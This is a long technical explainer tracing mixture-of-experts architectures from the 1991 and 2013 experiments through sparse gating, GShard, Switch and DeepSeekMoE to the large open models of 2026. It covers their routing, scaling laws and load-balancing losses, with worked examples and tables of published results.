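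Eigen and colleagues randomly shifted the standard images of handwritten digits by up to four pixels in each direction. After training, they averaged the gate values for each shift and each digit. The first layer's experts had divided the images by position, and each handled all ten digits about equally. The second layer's experts had divided them by digit, regardless of position. With four experts for ten digits, each handled a group, and easily confused digits, such as 3 and 5, tended to be in the same group.

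A plausible reason for this order is that an expert for one position can apply weights suited to it and pass on a vector that is much the same wherever the digit was, leaving the second router only the shape to sort by. The routers received neither position nor digit as a separate input, and the images contained both, so this is better evidence for spontaneous division than the "what" and "where" task, in which the router received a task label. But Eigen and colleagues had added the shifts, so they knew which two factors to look for. The division passes the prediction and recognition tests. The paper reports no experiments that removed experts or compared the divisions from repeated runs.

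Eigen and colleagues also tested the same design on speech. The network passed about a million short samples of English through a layer of four experts and then a layer of sixteen, and had to classify each sample as one of 40 speech sounds. Each pairing of experts seemed to handle a distinct portion of the samples, but the researchers found these portions harder to interpret than those for digits. Using sixteen experts in the second layer didn't reduce errors on new samples, since a network with only one expert there also got 55 percent wrong.

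On the digits, the deep mixture was about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Over four sizes, its test error ranged from 1.39 to 1.77 percent, compared with 1.30 to 1.67 percent for the ordinary network. It saved no computation, because every expert ran on every image. Eigen and colleagues wrote that to reach their goal of using a small part of the network for each input, they would have to keep only the top few experts.

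### The sparsely gated layer

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues built that version in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Their co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on the 1991 mixtures. Conditional computation had not yet produced large gains, and the team blamed practical obstacles. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most networks, are fast at arithmetic but slow at branching, so choosing among single units wastes much of their speed. Earlier experiments had also used at most 600,000 images, and the team doubted that so few labels could train millions of parameters, let alone billions.

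Their layer therefore switches whole feed-forward networks on and off. In the main language experiments each expert had about a million parameters. The output formula is the one Eigen and colleagues had used, but nearly all the gate values are now exactly zero and the layer skips those experts. The router first gives each expert a noisy score:

hᵢ = wᵢ · x + z · log(1 + exp(nᵢ · x))

Here x is the input vector, and wᵢ and nᵢ are two sets of router weights for expert i. The first term is the ordinary score. The second adds a random number z, drawn afresh for each expert from a bell curve around zero and scaled by the logarithm. This scaling factor is always positive, and the router learns it. The layer then keeps the k highest noisy scores and applies softmax only to those.

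Applied to the invented four-expert layer from the opening section, with k = 2 and some arbitrary noise, the procedure gives:

| Expert | Score | Noise | Noisy score | Gate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 0.31 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

Without noise, A and C would have run. The noise lets B run, and if B helps, the router learns to score it higher for similar inputs. This resembles the randomness Bengio had called for in 2013. Shazeer and colleagues used the noise mainly to help with load balancing, along with two balancing losses.

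Ordinary gradient descent trains the router along with the rest of the model, as long as k is at least 2. With k = 1, the softmax of a single score is always 1, so a small change in the router's weights would not affect the output, and the gradient would be zero. The layer's output jumps when an expert drops out of the top k. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but saw no problems from them in practice.

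This work came out before transformers existed. Its language model placed the mixture between two LSTM layers, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The model applied the same mixture at every position in the text, with a new choice of experts each time. A 20-word sentence therefore involved 20 choices, compared with two per image in the earlier model by Eigen and colleagues.

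### Keeping each expert busy

Skipping experts makes it harder to use a GPU efficiently. A GPU is efficient when it loads a set of weights once and applies them to many inputs, called a batch. If a batch has b inputs and each goes to k of n experts, the average expert receives only kb/n of them. With 1,000 inputs and 4 of 256 experts, the GPU loads an expert's million weights for only about 16 inputs on average.

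Large training runs usually place a full copy of the model on every device and give each copy its own batch. Shazeer and colleagues copied the LSTM layers and the router this way, but stored each expert on only one device and sent it the relevant inputs from every device. With d devices, the average expert receives kbd/n inputs. In the example, using 16 devices raises this from about 16 to 250. Because the mixture sits between the LSTM layers, it can also process all the positions in a text together once the first LSTM layer has finished. In the largest model of the main series, a batch held roughly 300,000 words, so each of the 4,096 experts still received almost 300 inputs on average.

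Inputs and outputs now have to travel between devices, which can take longer than the calculation itself. An expert with a larger hidden layer does more computation for each number sent, so the researchers chose the experts' size to suit the network as well as the task, giving each a hidden layer of a thousand or more units.

### More experts at about the same cost

The main experiment used a public collection of about 829 million words of news. Each model did 8 to 9 million multiply-and-add operations per word, not counting the final step of choosing a word from the vocabulary. Four experts ran at each position, no matter how many the layer held. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 45 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 45 equally likely words.

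| Experts | Parameters, without word vectors and final layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4, all running | 8.4 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 37.8 million | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 million | 35.7 |
| 1,024, in two levels | 1.08 billion | 34.6 |
| 4,096, in two levels | 4.30 billion | 34.1 |

In the two larger models, a first router picked two of 16 groups and a second picked two experts within each group, much like the trees of Jordan and Jacobs. The two-level arrangement did not improve results by itself, since a two-level model with 256 experts scored 36.0. Four dense models with about the same amount of computation scored between 44.7 and 46.1, so the improvement came from the extra experts.

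Most of the improvement came from going from 4 to 256 experts, which lowered perplexity by 9.3. Going from 256 to 4,096 lowered it by only another 1.6. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the larger models needed more text, so they trained a second series on about 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection. In that series, perplexity fell from 47.0 for a dense model to 28.9 with 65,536 experts, then rose slightly to 29.2 with 131,072. After training on only a tenth of that text, perplexity stopped improving beyond 16,384 experts.

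In the first series, the model with 4,096 experts ran more slowly than dense models that did the same amount of arithmetic. It averaged 0.74 trillion operations per second on each GPU, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for the dense models. More computation still improved the results. The best published dense model used about 17 times as much computation per word as the 4,096-expert model and scored slightly worse after ten passes through the text, at 34.7, but it improved to 30.6 after a hundred. A mixture with about 4.4 billion parameters and nearly as much computation as that dense model reached 28.0 in ten passes.

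One result, on translating several languages with a single model, was closer to the 1991 aim of dividing a task among specialists. Researchers at Google had earlier trained one dense model on twelve language pairs, and it did worse than twelve separate models. Shazeer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 512 experts in each mixture layer, two of which ran at a time. Their model had 8.7 billion parameters instead of 278 million but needed about half the computation per step. It beat the dense multilingual model on 11 of the 12 pairs, by up to 5.84 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. It also beat the separate models on eight pairs, including all six that translate into English. It did worse than the dense multilingual model on English to Korean, which Shazeer and colleagues attributed to overtraining, because the rarer pairs had few examples and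 the training data repeated them many times.

The dense multilingual model had to learn twelve tasks and did worse at them than twelve separate models, which is the situation Jacobs and colleagues described. Shazeer and colleagues, however, explain the separate models' advantage by their twelve times greater total capacity and training. The new model had about 31 times as many parameters as the dense multilingual one, so its success could come from dividing the tasks among experts, from greater capacity, or from both. A dense model of equal size could have helped to separate these explanations, but the layer was designed to avoid the computation such a model requires.

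### The objectives of 1991 and 2017

| | 1991 mixture | 2017 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Reduce interference between subtasks | Add parameters at little extra cost |
| Position | The whole model | One layer among others |
| What training scores | Each expert's own answer | The model's prediction, after blending |
| Experts that run in training | All | The top k |
| Idle experts | Accepted | Penalized |

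The third row is the most relevant to what experts learn. The 2017 layer adds up the outputs of its chosen experts, so no expert has to produce the whole answer. The error is again measured on the blended output, an approach Jacobs and colleagues had rejected because it encouraged experts to cooperate.

Blending also changes what the router learns. Suppose two chosen experts output 4.8 and 8 when the correct answer is 5, with gate values of 0.95 and 0.05. The blend is 4.96, which is slightly too low. Training on the blend's error therefore raises the second expert's gate value, even though that expert is off by 3. Under the 1991 likelihood error, the second expert's responsibility would be about 0.0006, and its gate value would fall towards zero. With blending, an expert can receive inputs because its error offsets another expert's, which makes it harder to infer its role from the inputs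 it receives.

The change came more from the layer's position in the network than from a wish for the experts to cooperate. The 1991 formulas compare each expert's output with the correct answer, but a vector in the middle of a network has no correct answer. One could run the rest of the network once for every expert and score each prediction separately, but that would take far more computation, and with several mixture layers the combinations would multiply, as Bengio had warned. When the experts are whole models, a mixture can save computation without blending their outputs. In 2017 Gross et al., in *Hard Mixtures of Experts for Large Scale Weakly Supervised Vision*, assigned each image to a single expert, trained the experts independently, and also got models that took little computation to run for their size.

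Experts in the 2017 layer still compete, however, to be among the k that run. Those left out get no correction, so the separation is in this respect stricter than in the 1991 simulations, where each case adjusted every expert at least slightly. With 4 of 4,096 experts running, the average expert processes about a thousandth of the text. Because k is fixed and small, the layer also can't use many experts on every case, which is the outcome Jacobs and colleagues wanted to avoid.

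The experts that run together still cooperate. Four experts out of 256 can form about 175 million different sets. If an expert constantly runs with different ones, no particular expert will reliably cancel its errors, which should push it towards outputs that are useful in many combinations. If the router keeps choosing the same experts together, they may come to share a task that none of them performs alone. The output formula allows both outcomes. Even if only one expert ran, it would not have to produce a whole answer in the 2017 model, because the model adds the layer's output to the layer's input and passes the result to another LSTM layer.

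Direct evidence also shows that experts can specialize under a blended error. Eigen and colleagues trained both their mixtures on the final prediction, without top-k selection, and still got experts that specialized in positions and digits. Shazeer and colleagues report that their experts became "highly specialized based on syntax and semantics", and that gate values grew more diverse without a penalty to encourage it. They support the claim of specialization with sample contexts for three of the 2,048 experts in one layer, which show that some experts had a recognizable preference but not how common such experts were. These results contradict the prediction that blending keeps experts from specializing. The argument from blending is more convincing as a reason to expect less from the specialties, because the objective no longer rewards an expert for handling a subtask on its own.

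The two designs have more in common than the table suggests. Jacobs and colleagues already described a router that sends each case "to one or a few experts". Their system also blended, though only after training, when it classified a vowel by taking a weighted average of all the experts' outputs. They cared about efficiency too, and reported faster learning on the vowels. Interference remained a concern in the later work. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for conditional computation, which were saving computation and reducing interactions between parameters.

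The 1991 model needed fewer training passes, a gain that depended on finding a division of the task that made each expert's job easy. The 2017 layer instead saves arithmetic by running four experts rather than thousands, and it would save the same amount if the router chose those four at random.

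## Scaling experiments in transformers, from GShard and Switch to the models of 2026

Shazeer and colleagues had put their experts between LSTM layers, but transformers soon replaced LSTMs in most language models. Researchers at Google then moved the expert layer into transformers, first for translation and later for general language modeling.

### Translation from 100 languages

In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models to translate from 100 languages into English. The paper is named after their software, which spreads a model over many chips. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In both, the researchers replaced every other feed-forward network with a layer of 128, 512 or 2,048 experts, each as large as an ordinary feed-forward network.

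Each token went to at most two experts. The second ran with a probability of twice its share of the two gate values. In the invented layer from the opening section, expert C has a gate value of 0.27, so it would run for about 54 percent of tokens with these gate values. Skipping an expert with a tiny gate value would barely change the output and would leave room for other tokens.

The models were trained on Google's TPU v3 chips, with as many processor cores as there were experts in a layer, so each core could hold one expert from every expert layer, much as each device had held its own experts in 2017. Increasing the number of experts from 128 to 2,048 made the computation take 1.7 times as long and raised communication between cores from 16 to 36 percent of the time spent in an expert layer and the transformer layer beside it.

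The next table multiplies cores by training time to give core-years. BLEU is the average over all the languages.

| Model | Experts per layer | Layers | Parameters | Core-years | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 128 | 12 | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| Mixture | 512 | 12 | 50 billion | 4.9 | 40.0 |
| Mixture | 2,048 | 12 | 200 billion | 7.5 | 41.3 |
| Mixture | 128 | 36 | 37 billion | 6.1 | 39.0 |
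| Mixture | 512 | 36 | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| Mixture | 2,048 | 36 | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |
| Dense | none | 96 | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 36.9 |
| 100 separate dense models | none | varied | 0.4 billion each | 29 | 30.8 |

The largest mixture trained for four days on 2,048 cores. The dense model needed about six weeks on the same number of cores and scored 7.4 points lower. Even the smallest mixture nearly matched the dense model's score, using less than a hundredth of its core time. But the dense model had many more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The dense model also did better than the smallest mixture on languages with little training data. Lepikhin and colleagues attribute this to transfer, in which a language with few examples benefits from what the model learns from others. A dense model leaves the most room for transfer because all the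 languages share every parameter.

Adding experts helped less as their number grew. In the 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts raised the average score by 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 raised it by another 1.3. The team also tried a 60-layer model with a trillion parameters but left out its results because of numerical problems.

GShard was partly motivated by the 1991 idea of dividing a task among specialists. Languages with plenty of data tend to get worse translations when they share a model with many others, because each has less of the model's capacity to itself and unrelated languages can interfere. Lepikhin and colleagues wanted some parts of the network to serve all languages and others to serve particular ones. Choosing those parts by hand is impractical for 100 languages, so they left it to the router. Adding experts helped most with the languages that had the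 most data, as this reasoning predicts. As with the multilingual model of 2017, however, the gain could also have come from the added capacity. BLEU scores measure only the finished translation, so they don't show whether the experts divided the tokens by language or by something else, such as grammar.

### One expert per token

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) sent each token to a single expert. The 2017 router could learn only if at least two experts ran. Switch removes this limit by applying softmax to all the scores before it picks the highest-scoring expert. In the opening example, expert A then has a gate value of 0.61, and the layer outputs 0.61 × (0.4, −0.2), or about (0.24, −0.12). Changing any expert's score changes the 0.61, so the prediction error can still train the router. Using one expert per token instead of two also halves the number of tokens each expert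 processes and reduces the data moved between chips.

Fedus and colleagues designed Switch to maximize a transformer's parameter count in a simple and computationally efficient way. Earlier scaling studies had varied model size, data and computation. The team proposed that the number of parameters also matters separately from the computation per token. They said that their model was better because of its sheer parameter count, and that this was by design.

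"Switch Transformers" compares Switch with T5, Google's family of dense transformers, on filling in missing pieces of web text. Switch-Base does the same computation per token as T5-Base, but its 128 experts in every other feed-forward layer raise the number of parameters from 0.2 billion to about 7 billion. All the models in the table were trained on the same hardware. The capacity factor is the maximum number of tokens an expert may accept, divided by the number it would get if tokens were split equally. The paper reports the logarithm of perplexity, which the table converts to perplexity.

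| Model | Experts per token | Capacity factor | Perplexity after 100,000 steps | Hours to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | dense | none | 5.65 | not reached |
| T5-Large | dense | none | 4.71 | 131.1 |
| Two-expert mixture | 2 | 2.0 | 4.70 | 68.7 |
| Switch-Base | 1 | 2.0 | 4.73 | 72.8 |
| Two-expert mixture | 2 | 1.0 | 4.82 | 80.1 |
| Switch-Base | 1 | 1.0 | 4.76 | 62.8 |

The threshold is a perplexity of about 4.5, which Fedus and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Switch-Base with a capacity factor of 1.0 reached it first, in less than half the time T5-Large took. With a capacity factor of 2.0, however, the mixture that sent each token to two experts reached the threshold sooner than Switch-Base, which used one, and had a lower perplexity.

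The size of the speedup depends on the dense model chosen for comparison. The Switch Transformers paper claims up to seven times faster training, based on comparing a 64-expert Switch-Base with T5-Base, which does the same computation per token. Switch-Base reached in 60,000 steps the quality that T5-Base reached in 450,000. The speedup was 2.5 times over T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much computation per token as Switch-Base. The paper also claims that Switch-C trains four times faster than T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters. Switch-C has 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, but does about a seventh as much computation per sequence as T5-XXL.

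Adding parameters brought diminishing returns here too. In one series, perplexity fell from 5.13 for a dense model with 223 million parameters to 4.50 for a Switch model with 1.1 billion. A further thirteenfold increase, to 14.7 billion parameters, lowered it only to 4.17.

Low perplexity didn't guarantee good performance on every task. Switch-XXL has about a quarter of Switch-C's parameters but does seven times as much computation. The two had similar perplexities, but Switch-XXL scored 89.6 on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C. Switch-XXL was trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL. It scored higher than T5-XXL on trivia questions, 47.5 to 42.9, but lower on a set of language-understanding tasks, 87.5 to 89.3. This suggests that the extra parameters helped more with storing facts than with reasoning, though the difference in training text makes the comparison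 less clear.

Translation quality, perplexity, speed and cost are measures of the whole model. They don't show which tokens reached an expert or what its output contributed, so these experiments can't determine the result of any of the four tests from the opening section.

### Smaller experts and shared experts

In 2024, Dai and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek designed DeepSeekMoE explicitly to make experts specialize. Their paper is subtitled "Towards ultimate expert specialization in mixture-of-experts language models". The design made two changes to the usual layer, and many later models adopted them.

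The first was to use more and smaller experts. Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs two of them per token. Cutting each expert into four gives 32 small ones, and running eight of those takes the same computation. The total number of weights also stays the same, but the number of possible combinations of experts rises from 28 to about 10.5 million. If one large expert held knowledge of both chemistry and football, a token about chemistry would have to run the whole expert. With small experts, the router could in principle choose only the useful part and combine it with others.

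The second change was to add shared experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. Processing nearly any text requires some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, and each routed expert might otherwise store its own copy. A shared expert could store this knowledge once, leaving the routed experts more room for specialized knowledge.

DeepSeekMoE also saved computation. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Greater Leverage* that the model, which had 16 billion parameters and used 2.8 billion per token, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. This result does not show whether the experts specialized. Dai and colleagues looked for evidence of specialization by disabling experts, as a later section describes.

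The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons for having many experts. The first is that small experts are supposed to reduce duplicated knowledge and allow finer combinations. The second is to test whether adding experts to a layer keeps lowering the loss while the active parameters stay fixed. PEER, an extreme case, selects from more than a million tiny experts.

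### Open models in 2026

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, have published detailed figures for some of the largest open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter counts for the two DeepSeek models, *Kimi K2* (2025) gives those for Kimi K2, and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives those for Kimi K3. "Routed" experts are those the router chooses from.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Shared experts | Reason given |
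|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 1 | Keeps the DeepSeekMoE design; overall aim is efficiency on long texts |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 | Same |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 384 | 8 | 1 | A larger pool lowers loss at the same active size |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | Less data sent to each expert makes room for more experts |

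Kimi K2's technical report gives the reason for the model's design in a caption, which Guo (2025) reproduces. Moonshot's researchers kept eight routed experts and one shared expert active, varied the size of the pool, and found that larger pools improved performance. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that a layer normally sends a token's full vector to every selected expert, so traffic between chips grows with the number of active experts. Kimi K3 compresses the vector first, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 according to the model card, and sends the full-size version only to the shared experts. Moonshot claims that K3 as a whole scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, attributes that figure to changes in attention and in the connections between layers as well as to the experts.

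DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or 3.1 percent. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, or 3.7 percent. The routers select an even smaller share of the experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they select 6 of 384, or 1.6 percent. The share of active parameters is larger because every token also uses the attention weights and the shared expert.

DeepSeek's published dimensions for V4-Pro imply that about half of the weights that process a token are the same for every token. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, about 66 million in all. With 384 experts in each of 61 layers, the routed experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses six routed experts per layer, which total 24 billion parameters across all layers. The shared experts add 4 billion, and attention and the remaining parts add 21 billion.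 The proportion in Kimi K3 is similar. Even if each routed expert had a clear task, it would perform that task together with a large network that all the experts share.

Smaller open models use fewer experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) lists 8 of 128 experts as active for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 4 of 64 for GLM-4.7-Flash. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B uses 4 of 128, and according to the survey, its small active size is meant to let it run locally. A newer open model, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion (6.1 percent) are active. The report ranks it first or second among open models on most of its coding and agentic tests, though nearly every rival in the comparison has more active parameters.

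Parameter counts alone don't predict quality. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The later DeepSeek-V4-Flash has less than half as many in total and about a third as many active, yet it scored higher on most of DeepSeek's own benchmarks. DeepSeek credits improvements in architecture, data and training, so the gain can't be attributed to the experts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter or expert counts for their leading closed models, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Google has described several Gemini models as sparse mixtures of experts. Outside researchers can't see how the experts in these models divide tokens, so what they know about specialization comes from open models.

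### Experts chosen by a fixed rule

Both DeepSeek-V4 models use a fixed rule to choose experts in their first three expert layers, and learn the routing in the rest. The rule is a hash function that picks the experts from the token's number in the vocabulary, so the same token always goes to the same experts, whatever the sentence is about. DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary dense feed-forward networks in its first few layers.

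With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 6 of 384 experts per token, each expert in V4-Pro's hash-routed layers serves about 2,000 different tokens if the rule spreads them evenly. The rule doesn't require those tokens to be related. A list of them would predict exactly what reaches the expert, so the division passes the prediction test, but the division would probably fail the recognition test. The experts can still adapt to the tokens they receive and add to the model's capacity. DeepSeek's use of hash routing in a leading model is good evidence that an expert layer can be useful without a readable division. However, only three layers use hash routing, and the routers in all the later layers are trained.

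Those trained routers can also make learning unstable. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in loss coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make those values worse. To counter this, it chose each token's experts using an older copy of the model's weights and used the current weights for the rest of the computation. DeepSeek switched this on only when the loss jumped and reports that it did not harm the model's performance.

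### How many experts, and how small

Researchers use scaling laws to choose a design before paying for a large training run. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict how larger models will perform.

Tian and colleagues, who work at Ant Group in China, trained over 300 models. They measured efficiency leverage, the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the computation a mixture needs. A leverage of 2 means that the mixture needs half as much. With the computation per token fixed, the loss kept falling as they enlarged the pool of experts, down to the smallest active share they tested, 0.8 percent. Their formula for the leverage depends on three things, which are the active share of the experts (A), the size of the experts and the training budget. For a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations and experts close to the best size,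 it reduces to approximately

leverage = (A + 0.016)^(−0.65)

This form uses a base-10 logarithm for the budget and a base-2 logarithm for the expert size, an interpretation that reproduces the paper's main results.

| Active share of experts | Predicted leverage |
|---|---|
| 100% (dense) | 1.0 |
| 12.5% | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 11 |

The constant 0.016 makes the curve level off, so the predicted leverage never rises above about 15, even when the active share is close to zero. At a fixed active share, leverage increases with the training budget, which makes mixtures more attractive for large models.

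Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model had a lower loss and slightly better results on other tasks, although the dense model used about seven times as much computation. This result supports the formula well, but it covers only one pair of models.

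Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained over 2,000 smaller models, with up to 300 million active parameters and 6.6 billion in total. They found that adding experts kept improving results, even when the expert layers held 128 times as many parameters as they used per token. The smallest mixtures, with 10 or 20 million active parameters, did worse than dense models. With 5 to 20 times as much training data, their results resembled those at 50 million active parameters, where mixtures often did better than dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when the training data repeats. Shazeer and colleagues had given a similar explanation for their poor results on English-to-Korean translation.

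The best size for an expert is less certain. A 2024 law by Krajewski and colleagues, which *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reproduces, has the form

L = c + (g / G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of active parameters, D the amount of data, and G the granularity, which rises as the experts get smaller. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Since G appears only in a denominator, the formula predicts that smaller experts always lower the loss.

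Later experiments found a limit to how small experts should be. Tian and colleagues got the lowest loss from experts whose hidden layer was roughly one twenty-fourth as wide as that of a conventional feed-forward network. The loss rose again with smaller experts, and uneven routing made the best size larger. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) held total and active parameters nearly constant and varied only how finely they were divided. Its smaller model did best with 16 of 256 experts active and its larger one with 8 of 128, but even the worst setting raised the loss by only about 1 percent. Li and colleagues found that the best size depended mainly on the number of active parameters. The best experts were a quarter to a half the size of a conventional feed-forward network with 50 million active parameters, and an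 eighth or less with 300 million.

By the same measure, an expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a ninth the size of a conventional network, much larger than the best size in the Ant Group experiments. DeepSeek gives no reason for choosing this size. One possible reason is that using many tiny experts splits the work into small calculations, which chips perform less efficiently.

### Whether division itself lowers the loss

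In another experiment, Li and colleagues cut an ordinary feed-forward network into two, four or eight pieces without adding parameters. Every piece ran on every token, and the outputs were weighted either equally or by a learned router. This made the models worse at every size. The team concluded that mixtures improve mainly because they have more parameters, and that splitting a network has no benefit of its own. The experiment shows that a router's weighting is not enough to make a divided network better than a whole one, but it can't rule out a benefit from choosing the right pieces for each token, because it never skipped any.

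Shared experts are meant to store common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialize. If this works, adding them should lower the loss. Tian and colleagues found a small benefit and recommend one shared expert for large models. Li and colleagues found that adding one left the loss about the same or made it worse in every configuration. The two teams used models of different sizes, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both consider the effect minor compared with that of the number of experts. Both also judged the designs by loss, so neither result shows whether the routed experts became more specialized.

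The teams disagree less about how to choose the number of experts. Li and colleagues advise setting each expert's size according to the active parameters, then adding as many experts as memory allows. Their results also count against using only one expert per token, as Switch did, because those models fell below the trend for the rest. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that communication between chips often limits how small the active share can be in large systems. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law to 150 training runs and takes the costs of a computing cluster into account, because the design that needs the least arithmetic may not be the best one for the machines that run it.

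Some teams copy expert counts that have worked elsewhere. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses 8 of 288 experts in all its experiments. It bases this choice on earlier scaling studies and the published designs of leading models, and says the counts are not optimized for the scale of its experiments.

Developers thus choose the number of experts mostly by its effect on loss, memory and communication. DeepSeekMoE is the main exception, because it uses small and shared experts partly to encourage specialization. Later models that adopted those features may also have gained some specialization, but the scaling studies would support the same numbers of experts even if they had not.

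To get specialists in named subjects for V4, DeepSeek instead trained separate copies of the whole model for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and called each copy an expert. It then trained a single model to imitate their outputs. The developers chose the subjects in advance, but nothing in this procedure assigns mathematics or coding to particular experts inside the final model's layers.

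## Experiments on load balancing

A hash rule like the one in DeepSeek-V4's first expert layers can spread tokens evenly by design, but a trained router needs load balancing to do the same. Balancing affects what experts learn because it penalizes some ways of dividing the work more than others during training.

### Why routers collapse

Expert collapse comes from the feedback loop between the router and the experts. In their 2013 experiments, Eigen and colleagues found that the experts that did best on the first few examples later overpowered the rest, and Shazeer and colleagues saw the same loop in 2017. Top-k routing makes this loop harder to escape, because an expert that never reaches the top k gets no corrections. An early lead is enough for an expert to be favoured, even if others would have handled the same inputs just as well with equal training.

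Idle experts did no harm in the small mixtures of 1991, but in a large language model they take up memory and contribute nothing. Uneven use also slows training because the experts are usually on different chips. According to *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025), the time a GPU spends on an expert layer is roughly proportional to the number of tokens its experts receive, and the other GPUs wait for the slowest one. If one of 16 GPUs gets three times its fair share, the layer takes about three times as long, and the other 15 are idle for most of that time. The paper tracked the loads in a training run and found that they were heavily skewed, especially early on, and varied considerably from one small batch to the next.

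Training every expert well and keeping every device busy require balance over different amounts of text. An expert is well trained if it gets enough tokens over the whole run, even if it gets none in many batches. Keeping the devices busy requires an even load at every step, but only between devices. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out that experts on one device can have unequal loads as long as the devices' totals are close. DeepSeek-V2 therefore balanced experts, devices and communication separately.

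### A running limit and two losses

Eigen and colleagues kept a running total of each expert's gate values. Whenever an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a fixed margin, they set its gate value to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Suppose four experts have totals of 55, 15, 15 and 15 after 100 examples, and the margin is 20. The average is 25, so the first expert is 30 above it and its gate value is set to zero. Each further example raises the average by 0.25, so after 40 examples the expert is back within the margin and can be used again.

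The researchers later removed the limit and continued training the network. The limit probably did little to hinder the experts' division by position and digit, because the random shifts made all positions equally likely and the ten digits are about equally common in the dataset.

Shazeer and colleagues replaced the hard limit with penalties. They defined an expert's importance as the sum of its gate values over a batch, and added this term to the training loss:

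importance loss = w × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts collect 55, 15, 15 and 15 percent of the gate values, the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.48. It is zero if they all collect equal shares.

Experts with equal importance can still receive different numbers of tokens, because one may get a few tokens with large gate values and another many tokens with small ones. A second penalty, the load loss, therefore applies the same formula to the number of tokens each expert receives. That number is discrete, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. The researchers instead used a smooth estimate based on the router's random noise. For each token, they computed the probability that an expert would be in the top k if only its own noise were redrawn.

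In the earlier example with noise, expert C had a score of 1.0 and needed to beat 1.1 to reach the top two. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a fresh draw would put C in the top two with a probability of about 0.42, so the token adds 0.42 to C's estimated load. This probability rises smoothly with C's score. The researchers also started all the router's weights at zero, so that at first routing depended only on noise and the load was roughly even.

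They tested the two losses on a language model with 256 experts, four of which ran for each word.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without balancing, the busiest of the 256 experts processed about 28 percent of all words, compared with a mean of 1.6 percent. The model did no better than a balanced one with only 32 experts, which had a perplexity of 39.7. The uneven loads may explain this. Their standard deviation was 3.01 times their mean, as it would be if about 25 experts shared the work equally and the other 231 did nothing. The unbalanced model therefore had roughly the effective capacity of 25 experts, although it needed memory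 for all 256.

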